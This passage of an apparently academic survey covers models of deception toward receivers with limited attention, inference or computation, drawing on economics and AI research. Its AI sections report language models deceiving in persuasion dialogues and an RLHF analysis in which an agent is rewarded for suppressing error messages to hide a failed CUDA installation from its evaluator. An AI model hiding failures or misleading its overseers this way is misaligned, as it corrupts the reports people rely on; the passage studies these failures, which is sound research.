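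The seller's silence about the size of the house adds nothing to the score, because the benchmark is the buyer's belief before the conversation. Under Sobel's benchmark, avoiding the subject would be deceptive towards this buyer, because the seller could have answered honestly. Dividing by n also makes the same net effect count for less in a longer conversation.

In the experiments, language models played both parts in four kinds of dialogue. A seller tried to get a buyer to a house showing, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two agents divided a set of items. Abdulhai and colleagues then gave a language model the dialogue and asked it what the listener believed. The receiver in the reported scores is therefore a language model told nothing about possible deception, and the 1 − ε rule describes this receiver only to the extent that the model follows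 the rule.

Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, and a measure of how far the listener's beliefs had moved in either direction correlated at 0.738. Three other measures ignore the listener and ask a judge model whether each statement is false, whether it is deceptive, or how deceptive it is. Their correlations ranged from 0.584 to 0.672. With so few dialogues, the gap between the first two measures could easily be chance. But both measures that track the listener did better than all three that don't, which is some evidence that people judge deception partly by its effect. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) also measures an effect, the reward a victim loses by reasoning less deeply about the deceiver than a more sophisticated agent would.

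Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and several versions of Llama 3.1, and reported that the models deceived in about 26% of turns when nobody had asked them to. That figure matches the average of the judge's simple count over the four tasks, so it does not seem to depend on the listener. Average belief misalignment was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Instruction tuning, which is meant to make models safer and more helpful, had mixed effects. It raised the largest Llama model's score from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task and lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task.

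They then used the measure as a penalty in training. On the house task, a small Llama model trained this way scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, a 77.6% reduction. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The training teaches the model not to mislead one particular listener, which has access to the whole dialogue, so a remark that misleads only people in a hurry might go unpenalized.

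### Evaluators who see only part of the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human evaluators compare samples of a system's behaviour, and training steers the system towards what they prefer. The evaluator is thus a receiver, and the message is whatever the evaluator sees of the system's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who sees only part of that work.

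G is how good a course of events really is by the evaluator's values, and G_obs is how good the evaluator expects it to be from what is visible. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero when there is no excess. Lang and colleagues compare the system's policy with a reference policy, normally the best one by G. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but is really worse. For example, a student might spend a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done and leave no time to plan the next step.

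They prove that if training settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, the policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals apparent value minus real value. This difference is larger for a policy that looks better than the best one but is really worse, so that policy must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both.

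In their main example, an agent installs some graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, success with CUDA brings the total to 11, and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure then produces the same log as stopping after the drivers, and the evaluator would value such a hidden failure at −4 − r. Let p be the probability that the evaluator, on seeing this log, gives to a hidden failure. The log then looks worth

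(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p(5 + r).

A visible failure looks worth −4, so hiding the failure looks better whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 5, training rewards hiding the failure unless the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is at least as likely as not. If r is 0, training rewards hiding it whenever the evaluator has any doubt that a failure was hidden.

Suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. An evaluator with p above the threshold rates the resulting log below one that shows a failure, so training produces an agent that attempts the CUDA installation anyway, with full logging, which is an example of overjustification. Grossman's suspicious buyers do no such harm because an honest seller can prove how many apples there are without giving anything up, whereas an agent that stopped has no such way to prove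 that it did.

Lang and colleagues also consider an evaluator who knows the system's policy and is an ideal Bayesian reasoner. This evaluator's expectations are right on average, so every policy's apparent value equals its real value, even if the evaluator sees nothing. No policy can then look better than the best one, so there is no deceptive inflation relative to it. Seeing only part of what happens is harmful here only if the evaluator is also wrong about what the system tends to do. They call the ideal case unrealistic and don't rely on it elsewhere.

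A designer who knew how the evaluator forms beliefs could correct for them. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, and training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. The researchers say one of those three successes was partly luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to identify the best policy. They also give an example in which no comparison feedback could lead to the best behaviour, because two different outcomes look identical to the evaluator.

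An evaluator may see everything a system did and still not understand it, as when reading a long mathematical proof. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) distinguishes this case from one where the evaluator cannot see what the system did. It also stops treating belief as a probability distribution over complete courses of events, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic for people. Instead, the evaluator judges how strongly each of a few features is present, and these judgements need not fit any possible course of events.

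In one example, an evaluator judges computer code on whether it is vulnerable to attack, contains syntax errors, is simple, and is valid. One sample is valid but vulnerable, so its true features are (1, 0, 0, 1). The evaluator sees all of the code but misses the vulnerability, and so perceives (0, 0, 0, 1). If the evaluator notices no vulnerability in any sample, the feedback gives no information about whether vulnerabilities are bad, and a learning system could infer that they are good. Adding one sample in which the evaluator spots a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, provided the designer knows what the evaluator perceived in each case.

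The earlier overestimation error also occurs here. If a vulnerability is worth −5 to the evaluator, the evaluator overrates the sample by 5, even though the system concealed nothing. The first evaluator fails at the receiver's task of taking in the message, while the second takes it in but fails at the task of working out what it implies.

### Limits on choice

Other researchers limit the receiver's choice of action but not its inference. They mostly use Bayesian persuasion, a model in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for choosing messages and the receiver knows the rule.

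In *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, Yang and Zhang (2024) illustrate Bayesian persuasion with an apple that is good with probability 1/3. A buyer gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 on a bad one, so without more information the buyer refuses. The seller promises to call all good apples and 49.9% of bad ones "probably good", and the rest "definitely bad". An apple called "probably good" has just over a 1/2 chance of being good, so the buyer buys it. The seller makes a sale about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third under full honesty.

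The scheme is fragile, because a buyer who thought the prior chance of a good apple was 0.32 would never buy. Yang and Zhang therefore let the receiver take any action whose expected payoff is within δ of the best. In the apple example, if δ is 0.2, a seller who wants to be certain of the sale has to raise the buyer's belief that the apple is good above 0.6, and so can pass off at most a third of the bad apples. In general, recommending an action is no longer enough, and Yang and Zhang found simple cases in which a sender who only recommends actions gets at most half of the best possible payoff.

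Quantal response makes the mistakes random. In Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, a receiver who expects v₁ from acting and v₀ from not acting will act with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β(v₀ − v₁))).

At β = 0 the receiver chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the better action. A message that barely favours buying persuades such an apple buyer only about half the time. With β = 3, the seller does best by passing off roughly a fifth of the bad apples as good, compared with nearly half when the buyer chooses perfectly. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that when the receiver has two actions and the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, the sender's best scheme reveals less as the receiver becomes more rational.

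A third limit is a quota. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, describe a professor who praises two students equally until the department says it can interview only one, and then acknowledges that one is slightly stronger. A tighter quota never hurts the receiver when there are two possible states and the sender prefers the receiver's action to fit the state, but it can hurt the receiver when there are three states.

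In all of these models the receiver's posterior is exact, so a definition based on probabilities still applies, although the sender may choose different messages. A definition that infers belief from behaviour is harder to apply. If the receiver in the war game follows quantal response with β = 2, the sender still does best by always defending, and the receiver's probability that the sender is strong is still 0.9. After seeing a defence, the receiver attacks with probability 0.17. This matches neither the 0.12 it would use if it had observed strength nor the 0.88 if it had observed weakness.

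Quantal response comes from random noise in how the receiver values each action. If the noise stays the same when one asks what the receiver would have done, the belief test has three possible results for a weak sender. In about 71% of cases, the receiver believes that the sender is strong. In about 5%, it attacks but would have held back if it had observed strength, so it counts as believing that the sender is weak. In the remaining 24%, it would do the same thing whatever it observed, so it has no belief. The sender deceives the receiver only in the first group, although the receiver's probability is 0.9 in all three.

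When approximate best response permits more than one action, the test gives no definite answer because the model doesn't determine which one the receiver would take. Under a strict enough quota, the receiver may have no belief by this test. An army with no troops left to send, for example, will not attack regardless of what it learns, so by the test it has no belief about the enemy's strength. The survey's functional definition, by contrast, excludes almost nothing. It requires the action to be rational "under some bounded rationality or decision model", and under quantal response every action has some probability.

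## Receivers who read or sample only part of what is said

By Sobel's definition, a long report can be deceptive because most readers never reach the sentence that matters. Sobel takes the chance of finding that sentence as given, but economists have modelled what determines it. Some fix the share of an audience that misses information, some let each receiver decide how much attention is worthwhile, and some assume that receivers judge from one or two examples. In each case, a calibrated receiver allows for what it has not seen, and so is right on average. Other receivers infer too much from the little they saw, or too little from having seen nothing.

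### Missed disclosures and unquestioned silence

Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to a Credulous Audience*, keep the setting of the unravelling argument but change the audience. The seller wants the audience's average estimate to be as high as possible. If the seller discloses, a fraction α_D of the audience takes it in, and the rest keep their prior. If the seller says nothing, a fraction α_W asks why and draws the right conclusion, and the rest keep their prior. Normally α_D is larger than α_W, because people notice events more readily than non-events.

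In equilibrium the seller discloses any quality θ at or above a threshold θ*, which satisfies

θ* = γ E[θ] + (1 − γ) E[θ | θ < θ*], where γ = (α_D − α_W) / α_D.

In Grossman's example of the box of up to 100 apples, if 80% of buyers notice a label and 40% wonder about a missing one, then γ is 1/2. Sellers with 33 apples or more label the box, and the rest leave it unlabelled. A seller with exactly 33 does equally well either way. With a label, the average estimate is 0.8 × 33 + 0.2 × 50 = 36.4. Without one, the buyers who wonder about the missing label expect 16 apples and the others still expect 50, which gives 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 50 = 36.4. Unravelling therefore stops about a third of the way up the range, and buyers on average expect 54.4 apples when the true average is 50.

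In this model, sellers disclose less when buyers are taught to read labels. If every buyer noticed labels but still only 40% wondered about missing ones, the threshold would rise to 38, because labelling a poor box would hurt the seller more. If buyers overlooked labels as often as they overlooked missing ones, every seller would disclose, however inattentive the buyers were. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite evidence that share prices respond less to earnings announced on a Friday, and that firms are much more likely to announce bad news then.

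If a seller with 20 apples keeps quiet, the audience's average probability for "20" is about 0.02, whereas a label would have raised it to about 0.8. The silence is therefore deceptive under Sobel's test. If the benchmark is the prior, the silence is not deceptive, because the probability rose from 0.01 when the suspicious buyers ruled out the higher numbers.

Buyers who keep their prior when they see no label are not calibrated. Suppose instead that every buyer misses one label in five and knows it. A buyer who sees no label then weighs the chance that there wasn't one against the chance of having missed it, and expects about 31 apples. Sellers with fewer than that still omit the label, so inattention is enough to stop the unravelling. But the buyers are now calibrated, with estimates that average 50, so the excess optimism came from credulity.

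With a single seller, a law that forces more disclosure makes the audience's beliefs more accurate. It may not when two sellers compete for the same attention, because forcing one to disclose more distracts people from the other, who responds by disclosing less. Hirshleifer and colleagues give a numerical case in which forcing both to disclose a little more makes beliefs less accurate overall. This happens when the disclosures are so eye-catching that each takes nearly all the attention from a silent rival.

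### Attention at a price

In a model of rational inattention, the receiver chooses how much to miss. The idea goes back to the economist Christopher Sims. Taking in information is costly, and the receiver picks a signal s, meaning some imperfect way of observing the state θ, and then an action a, so as to maximize

E[u(a, θ)] − λ I(θ; s).

The first term is the expected payoff. In the second, λ is the price of attention and I(θ; s) is the mutual information between state and signal, which measures how much the signal reduces the receiver's uncertainty on average:

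I(θ; s) = H(prior) − E[H(posterior)], with H(μ) = −Σ μ(θ) ln μ(θ).

The entropy H is zero when the receiver is certain and largest when all states seem equally likely to it. The receiver need not notice what a sender wants it to notice. It attends to the distinctions that matter most to its decision and ignores the rest. It updates by Bayes' rule on whatever it takes in, so it is calibrated by construction.

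A sender can still exploit it. In *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2023), the firm sets λ itself, for instance by offering or refusing a free trial, or by hiding useful facts among irrelevant ones. To put numbers on the model, suppose that 30% of products suit the customer. A suitable product is worth 2 to her and an unsuitable one is worth −1, so without research she would buy only if the chance of a suitable one were above 1/3.

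- If λ is 0, she learns everything and buys only suitable products, so the firm makes a sale 30% of the time.
- If λ is 1.25, she does some research. She buys 74% of the suitable products and 21% of the unsuitable ones, and sales rise to 37%.
- If λ is above about 10, she does no research and buys nothing.

When she buys at the middle price, she believes the product has a 61% chance of suiting her, and 61% of the products she buys do suit her. Her beliefs are correct on average, but the firm still profits from her mistakes. If her prior had been above 1/3, the firm would have done best to make research impossible. A policy that reduces the loss from a bad purchase can make things worse, because it makes customers more willing to buy with partial information, which gives the firm a reason to keep its product hard to research.

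The definitions classify this firm differently. Sobel's definition concerns a sender who knows the state, but the firm sets λ before anyone knows whether the product suits the customer, so it has no private knowledge to conceal. The definition for structural causal games requires only that the sender not believe the false proposition. Under that definition, the firm deceives a customer who buys an unsuitable product, because she acts as though she had observed that it was suitable, and the firm raised λ to bring about such purchases without believing that this product was suitable.

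### When a well-meaning sender withholds

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, found that a sender who wants only to help an inattentive receiver may do better to withhold some information so that the receiver attends to the rest. Disclosing everything is always best only if there is a single issue, meaning two possible states.

Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), works out an example in which a teacher prepares a student for an exam. The answer θ to each question is "true" (1), "false" (−1) or "uncertain" (0). The student may hedge by giving any number a between −1 and 1, and loses (a − θ)² marks. The teacher cares only about the marks. The student also minds the effort, which lowers his payoff by κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after studying. The squared distance replaces mutual information and makes the problem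 easier to solve. The student knows the teacher's lesson plan when he decides how much of the lesson to take in.

Suppose the three answers are equally likely and κ is 0.6. If the lesson gives every answer in full, the student takes a shortcut and learns just enough to rule out either "true" or "false". He gives the other extreme a probability of 2/3 and "uncertain" a probability of 1/3, so he answers 2/3 or −2/3 and loses 0.22 marks per question. If the teacher instead presents about one in fifteen of the true and false questions as uncertain, the student finds full attention worthwhile, and his average loss falls to 0.045. The shortcut is less attractive because a few of the questions marked "uncertain" are now false, so he would lose more marks by treating them like the true ones.

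The best lesson changes as attention becomes more expensive. For three equally likely answers, the model gives these average losses:

| Cost of attention κ | Best lesson for the student's marks | Loss with that lesson | Loss with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Disclose everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.86 | Present some true and false questions as uncertain | 0 to 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 0.86 to 1.5 | Present every uncertain question as true (or every one as false) | 0.17 | 0.22 |
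| 1.5 to 2 | Present some uncertain questions as true and the others as false | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Above 2 | None helps, because the student ignores them all | 0.67 | 0.67 |

This is awkward for any rule that equates full disclosure with honesty. With κ at 0.6, the teacher presents some true questions as uncertain. The student gives "true" a probability of 0.06 for such a question, but would have been certain of it if the lesson had marked the question as true. Sobel's test therefore counts the presentation as deceptive. But across all the true questions, the student gives the right answer an average probability of 0.94 with this lesson and only 0.67 with full disclosure. For the uncertain questions, the figures are 0.88 and 0.33. He ends up better informed about every kind of question. If the test is wrong here, it is because it compares messages while holding the student's attention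 fixed, although his attention depends on the whole lesson plan.

One could still defend full disclosure because it leaves the student better off once his effort is counted. His total loss per question is 0.36 with full disclosure and 0.40 with the selective lesson. With the selective lesson, the teacher improves the student's marks by taking away an option the student would have preferred.

Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, study a similar problem, but their receiver must spend effort to decipher the sender's message, including any noise in it, and not just to learn the state. They too find that if there are only two states, full disclosure is always best for a sender who shares the receiver's interests. It is also best with any number of states if the receiver can process up to a fixed amount of information without effort, because it can discard what it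 doesn't want. Withholding information helps only when extra attention takes effort and the receiver has several things to attend to.

Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* models a receiver who has to accept or reject something, as when a boss reads a proposal. A helpful adviser gives a plain recommendation when the right choice is clear-cut and full details when it isn't. This leads the receiver to pay closer attention to the cases in between and make better decisions overall. A seller who wants only to sell does the opposite and supplies detail that distracts the buyer into mistakes, so the amount of detail is a poor guide to a sender's honesty.

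### Senders who choose complexity

A sender can also make a report harder to understand without changing its content. In *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012), a sender with a good or bad product submits a report to a certifier, who sees how complex the report is, decides how thoroughly to study it, and then approves or rejects the product. Studying the report produces a score that tends to be higher for good products, and more thorough study makes the score more informative. The certifier is fully rational. Senders with bad products can easily copy whatever senders with good ones do, so all reports are equally complex and the certifier can't infer a product's quality from the complexity of its report.

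The seller of a good product may want a complex report, even though a careful reader is more likely to recognize the product's quality. A certifier who understands little of the report has to rely more on the prior, so if the prior favours approval, the certifier lowers the pass mark.

In one version of the model, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of d for good products and −d for bad ones, where d grows with the certifier's understanding. Suppose 60% of products are good and both kinds of mistake are equally costly. The certifier then approves any score above ln(2/3)/(2d). If extra complexity cuts d from 0.4 to 0.2, the pass mark falls from −0.51 to −1.01. Good products then pass 89% of the time instead of 82%, and bad ones 79% instead of 54%, so both kinds of seller gain while the certifier makes more mistakes overall.

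This works only if the certifier leans towards approval and understands fairly little to begin with. With these figures, d has to be below 0.45. If the certifier leans towards rejection, a complex report makes it less perceptive and more severe, so sellers simplify. Complexity is therefore not a reliable sign of a bad product. *The Good, the Bad and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2020) reaches the same conclusion with a different model.

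The certifier is calibrated, yet the complex report of a bad product is deceptive by Sobel's test, because a simpler one would have made the certifier surer that the product was bad. Whether the complex report of a good product is deceptive depends on what the certifier would believe after a simple report, which Bayes' rule doesn't settle because nobody submits one in equilibrium. If the certifier would keep its prior belief about the product, a simple report would have led it closer to the truth, so the seller of a good product is deceiving it too. If the certifier would take a simple report as a sign of a bad product, the complex report is not deceptive.

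### Deceptive signals between cooperating parties

Manolo Martínez thinks it a mistake to judge signals one by one at all. In Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, sender and receiver jointly run a channel that turns states of the world into the receiver's acts. The tool for analysing it is rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect transmission. Distortion measures how bad an act is in a given state, from 0 for the best payoff in the game to 1 for the worst. The rate of the channel is the mutual information between states and acts. For any target level of distortion, one can calculate the lowest rate that achieves it:

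R(D) = min I(S; A), over all channels with average distortion of at most D.

The simplest game has three equally likely states, each with one right act, which both parties want. Avoiding all distortion takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. With no communication, the lowest possible distortion is 2/3. When interests differ, Martínez gives each party its own measure of distortion and looks for the lowest rate that meets both parties' targets.

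He applies this to the game that Skyrms uses to illustrate deception. Fallis and Lewis's imaginary species fits the same payoffs, with the female's payoff first and the male's second:

| Female | He goes to the land | He goes to the water | He goes to the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

No channel gives both sides 10 every time. With the channel that is best for the females, they average 10 and the males 8.7. With the one that is best for the males, the males average 10 and the females 4.7. Martínez considers the compromise halfway between these two channels. The male meets terrestrial females on the beach 70% of the time and on land 30%, meets amphibious females in the water 70% of the time and on the beach 30%, and always meets aquatic females in the water. The females then average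 7.3 and the males 9.3.

Suppose the female uses her signal to tell the receiver where to go. After the signal for "beach", he gives "amphibious" a probability of 0.3, down from 1/3. When an amphibious female sends this signal, it lowers the probability he gives to the truth, and she gains while he loses. She therefore deceives him by Skyrms's account, and the signal is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's stricter test. Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation, since the arrangement treats both sides evenly. He adds that a receiver can manipulate a sender too, by refusing to perform certain acts.

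One difficulty with the example, which Martínez acknowledges, is that the halfway arrangement is not an equilibrium, so somebody would have to hold the parties to it. Another is that the same channel can work without any misleading signals. Each type of female could identify herself truthfully, and the male could then choose the beach as often as the compromise requires. The payoffs and rate would be the same, but he would knowingly give up part of his payoff. This difference appears in the individual signals but not in the channel as a whole, so an account based only on the whole channel cannot capture it.

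The deception does not come from a shortage of capacity either. By Martínez's calculation, no achievable pair of targets in this game needs more than 0.92 bits, and the halfway channel uses about 0.74. Capacity does fall short in the simplest game if only two signals are allowed. The sender then has to use one signal for two of the states, and sending that signal raises the probability of a false state from 1/3 to 1/2. Skyrms would call that misinformation but not deception, because the sender would have done at least as well if the receiver had known the truth. Misinformation becomes deception only if the sender's and receiver's interests conflict.

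*Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, an online essay, accepts Martínez's mathematics but not his reluctance to criticize single signals. Its example is a health agency that advises the public against masks to save masks for doctors. The advice might be optimal as a way to manage a channel between facts and actions, but one can still distinguish messages designed to reflect the facts a listener needs from messages designed to control what the listener does. One reader replies that the agency would lose credibility and so have less influence next time, an effect that a one-off game leaves out. Another suggests judging a signal against the way most senders use it, since deceivers exploit the trust that other senders have earned. McWhirter's definition makes a similar comparison.

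### Judging an option by one draw

The receivers in the last few models know how the sender behaves and make full use of what they take in. People often do something simpler. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) describes a player who tries each action once, in reality or in imagination, and then adopts whichever turned out best. Someone new to a town might drive each route to work once and settle on the one that was fastest, even if a baseball game slowed traffic on the day they tried the route that is usually fastest. In equilibrium, the share of players who take each action equals the chance that it comes out best in such a trial.

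A player who tries each action once and picks the one that did best draws too much from what it saw. Suppose one product always gives a benefit of 1, and another gives 3 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The second is worth only 0.6 on average, but a fifth of customers will see it succeed and choose it. A calibrated customer would treat a single success as weak evidence. Economists have also modelled players who try an action several times, or who allow for the noise in a small sample.

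The procedure doesn't mention beliefs, so someone has to supply them before applying a definition of deception stated in probabilities. The obvious choice is to assume the customer is certain that the product will always do what it did the first time.

### Selling to customers who sample

Ran Spiegler has studied what firms do when they know that customers choose in this way. His paper *The Market for Quacks* (2006) models healers whose treatments do nothing. A patient recovers with probability α with or without treatment, and recovery is worth 1. Each patient hears one anecdote about each healer and one about somebody who went untreated, then picks the option that looks best after subtracting its price.

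If α is 0.2 and there is one healer, 16% of patients hear that the healer's patient recovered and the untreated person did not. The healer can charge them almost 1 each, so patients lose 0.16 on average. Competition makes this worse at first. With n healers, the average loss in equilibrium is

n α (1 − α)ⁿ,

which is 0.26 for two healers and 0.33 for four. Prices fall as healers enter the market, but more patients hear at least one success story. Beyond five healers, the effect on prices wins and the loss slowly declines.

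Every anecdote is true, and the healers don't select them. They choose only a price, which doesn't affect the patient's opinion of the treatment. By Sobel's definition, then, no price is deceptive, however wrong the patient is. But if a healer could have published the overall recovery rates and patients would have heeded them, withholding the rates would be deceptive towards these patients. A calibrated patient who already knew that healers in general achieve nothing would ignore the anecdotes and not pay for treatment.

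Spiegler's *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2006) models complicated prices, such as bank fees that vary with the situation. A customer checks one fee at random from each bank, chooses the bank where the fee they checked is lowest, and ends up paying that bank's average fee. No fee can exceed 1, the value of the service.

With two or more banks, the average fee in equilibrium is 1/2, and adding banks only makes the fees more uneven. Two banks spread their fees evenly between 0 and 1. With four, the fees range from 1 down to −1, where a negative fee is a bonus paid to the customer. The lowest fee a customer finds averages 1/3 with two banks and −1/7 with four, so a customer choosing among four banks typically expects to be paid but is then charged 1/2 on average. Each bank has an incentive to offer a few very low fees, which attract the customers who happen to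 see them, and to recover the money through its other fees.

Here the firm designs what the customer will sample. Suppose a bank could have stated its average charge in one line that customers would read and believe. The itemized list is then deceptive by Sobel's test, although every fee on it is genuine, because almost every customer ends up certain of a wrong average. A calibrated customer could read the same single fee without being deceived, because they would know how banks set their fees and conclude that the average was 1/2 whatever that fee was.

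## Receivers with limited computing power

A receiver can read every word of a message and still fail to work out what it implies. Suppose a lender charges 1.5% a month, and a borrower compares this with a rival loan at 19% a year. With compounding, 1.5% a month comes to 19.6% a year, so the first loan costs more. A borrower who just multiplies by 12 gets 18% and chooses the more expensive loan. This borrower has done the first of the receiver's four tasks, reading the message, but made an error in the second, working out what it implies.

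### Why exact inference is out of reach

The borrower needs only a calculator, but some inferences are too hard for every known method. Computer scientists study them in Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables and arrows with a table of probabilities for each variable. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast general method.

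Suppose a machine has 50 switches, each equally likely to be up or down. Its manual lists hundreds of conditions such as "switch 3 is up, or switch 17 is down, or switch 40 is up", and the machine is safe only if all of them hold. The probability that it is safe is above zero exactly when some combination of switch positions meets every condition, and deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard NP-hard problem. An ideal Bayesian receiver knows the answer as soon as it has read the manual, whereas trying every combination at a million per second would take about 36 years.

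In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 is also NP-hard. Always answering "1/2" gets within 1/2, and no fast method can guarantee a smaller fixed error on every network unless every problem in NP has a fast method too. Both results concern the worst case. Inference is easy in many networks, such as those with at most one path between any two variables.

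Computation can be hard for the sender too. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu (2016) proved that even calculating the best payoff a sender could get from persuasion can be extremely hard. This difficulty is separate from limits on the receiver, who remains rational and Bayesian in their model.

### Logically equivalent messages

The borrower's mistake is impossible in standard models of belief. These models represent a proposition as the set of states in which it is true, as with the claims about the one-ounce diamond. "1.5% a month" and "19.6% a year" are true in the same states (ignoring the rounding), so in these models they are one proposition with one probability. A receiver in such a model knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

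The economist Barton Lipman drops this property in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999). Lipman's agent may respond differently to two logically equivalent pieces of information because it may not realize they are equivalent. One can still describe the agent as maximizing expected utility if some of the states it considers are impossible. The borrower, for example, gives weight to a state in which the loan costs both 1.5% a month and 18% a year. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, also use impossible states to model someone who has to say whether a number is prime but cannot work it out.

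Neither work is about deception, but Sobel's definition can include impossible states unchanged. If a monthly quote leaves the borrower 95% sure that the loan is cheaper than its rival, when a yearly quote would have made it obvious that the loan is more expensive, then the monthly quote is deceptive, even though it is true and logically equivalent to the yearly one. An ideal receiver would form the same belief from either quote, so neither would be deceptive.

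### Computation at a price

One way to model a receiver with limited computing power is to lower its payoff as it uses more computation. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), players choose machines instead of actions. A machine is a program that takes a player's private information as input and outputs an action. It has a complexity on each input, such as its running time or memory use, and a player's payoff depends on these complexities as well as on the actions.

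In their opening example, a player sees a large odd number and may say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. Ordinary game theory ignores the cost of computation, so the player should work out the answer however long the number is. If the calculation costs more than the extra dollar a right answer pays, the player does best to decline. Guessing is worse than declining. Only about 3% of odd numbers with 100 binary digits are prime, but a player who always answered "not prime" would still lose about $27 on average.

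The borrower has a similar choice. Suppose that half of the lenders who quote monthly charge 1.4%, or 18.2% a year, and half charge 1.5%. On a loan of $10,000 for a year, someone who takes the monthly loan without doing the sum pays $1,886 in interest on average, less than the rival's $1,900. Someone who does the sum and picks the cheaper loan each time pays $1,858 on average. Doing the sum therefore saves an average of $28, and the borrower does better to skip it if avoiding the effort is worth more than that to them.

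Unlike the borrower who multiplies by 12, this borrower is calibrated and gives the monthly loan an even chance of being the more expensive one. A lender who charges 1.5% a month and quotes the monthly rate still deceives this borrower by Sobel's test, because a yearly quote would have revealed the truth. The same quote is not deceptive if the benchmark is the prior.

Halpern and Pass's players are limited only in what they compute during the game. They know how much computation every machine uses and how reliable it is, and finding the best one takes none of their limited computing power. Halpern and Pass think this assumption suits players with plenty of experience. If a player could choose a machine after seeing the number, the best choice would be one that prints the right answer without calculating anything. A model of someone who doesn't know the answer therefore has to make the player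 choose before seeing the number, or include impossible states.

Some familiar results fail when computation reduces a player's payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, if choosing at random carries a larger penalty than playing a fixed move, there is no equilibrium. Each player would rather avoid the extra penalty and play the move that beats the opponent's most likely one, and two fixed moves can't both be best replies to each other. A definition of deception that takes the receiver's beliefs from equilibrium couldn't be applied to such a game. Halpern and Pass give conditions that guarantee an equilibrium, for instance that choosing at random carries no penalty.

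The revelation principle also fails in this setting. Under this principle, if players can reach an outcome with a mediator's help, they can also reach it by truthfully telling the mediator everything. Halpern and Pass describe two players who must find out whether their long numbers are identical or differ in almost every digit. If long messages take too much effort to send, the players can succeed by sending only the first few digits, but not by sending everything.

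In the 2011 paper, the cost is often the cost of reading. A person has to guess whether a coin landed heads or tails, and reads reports that are independently right with some fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 0.8, a correct guess is worth 1 and each report costs 0.02 to read. Someone who decides in advance how many reports to read should read five, which gives a 94% chance of being right. Two more would add only 0.025 to the expected payoff and cost 0.04. Halpern and Pass use this to explain why first impressions matter so much. Their reports come in no particular order, but a seller who chose the order could put the unfavourable ones after the fifth, where this person would not read them.

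They also show that a message can be valuable to a limited receiver without changing any belief about the question at hand. Suppose a secret worth $1 million is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits, and someone has time for about a million attempts. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about what the secret is, so by the usual measure they are worthless. But they raise the person's expected gain from about $1 to $1 million. A definition of deception therefore has to use the belief the receiver reaches after whatever computation it chooses to do, because its belief on first hearing the message is the same with or without the hint.

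A sender can even offer full disclosure that is useless in practice. In another of their examples, someone can win 100 by guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant offers to reveal the number, but only after the guesser factors the product of two large primes. This conversation is worth 99 to an ideal receiver but nothing to anyone for whom the factoring takes too much computation.

### A fixed distortion of the Bayesian posterior

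A different approach is to let the receiver make the same kind of mistake every time. In de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, the receiver's belief is D(μ), where μ is the exact Bayesian posterior and D is a fixed function that may depend on the prior. A conservative receiver, for example, moves only part of the way from the prior to the posterior. The most common formula in the literature makes the receiver's belief in state θ proportional to

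σ(m | θ)^β P(θ)^α.

When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. If β is above 1, the receiver gives the message too much weight, and if α is below 1, it gives the prior too little.

Half-honest Sally's claim of high ability should raise Rayco's probability that she has high ability from 1/2 to 2/3. With β at 2, the probability rises to 4/5 instead. Giving her the demanding job becomes worthwhile at 3/4, so Rayco gives it to her. Her false claim, which was deceptive but harmless when Rayco was an ideal receiver, is now harmful too.

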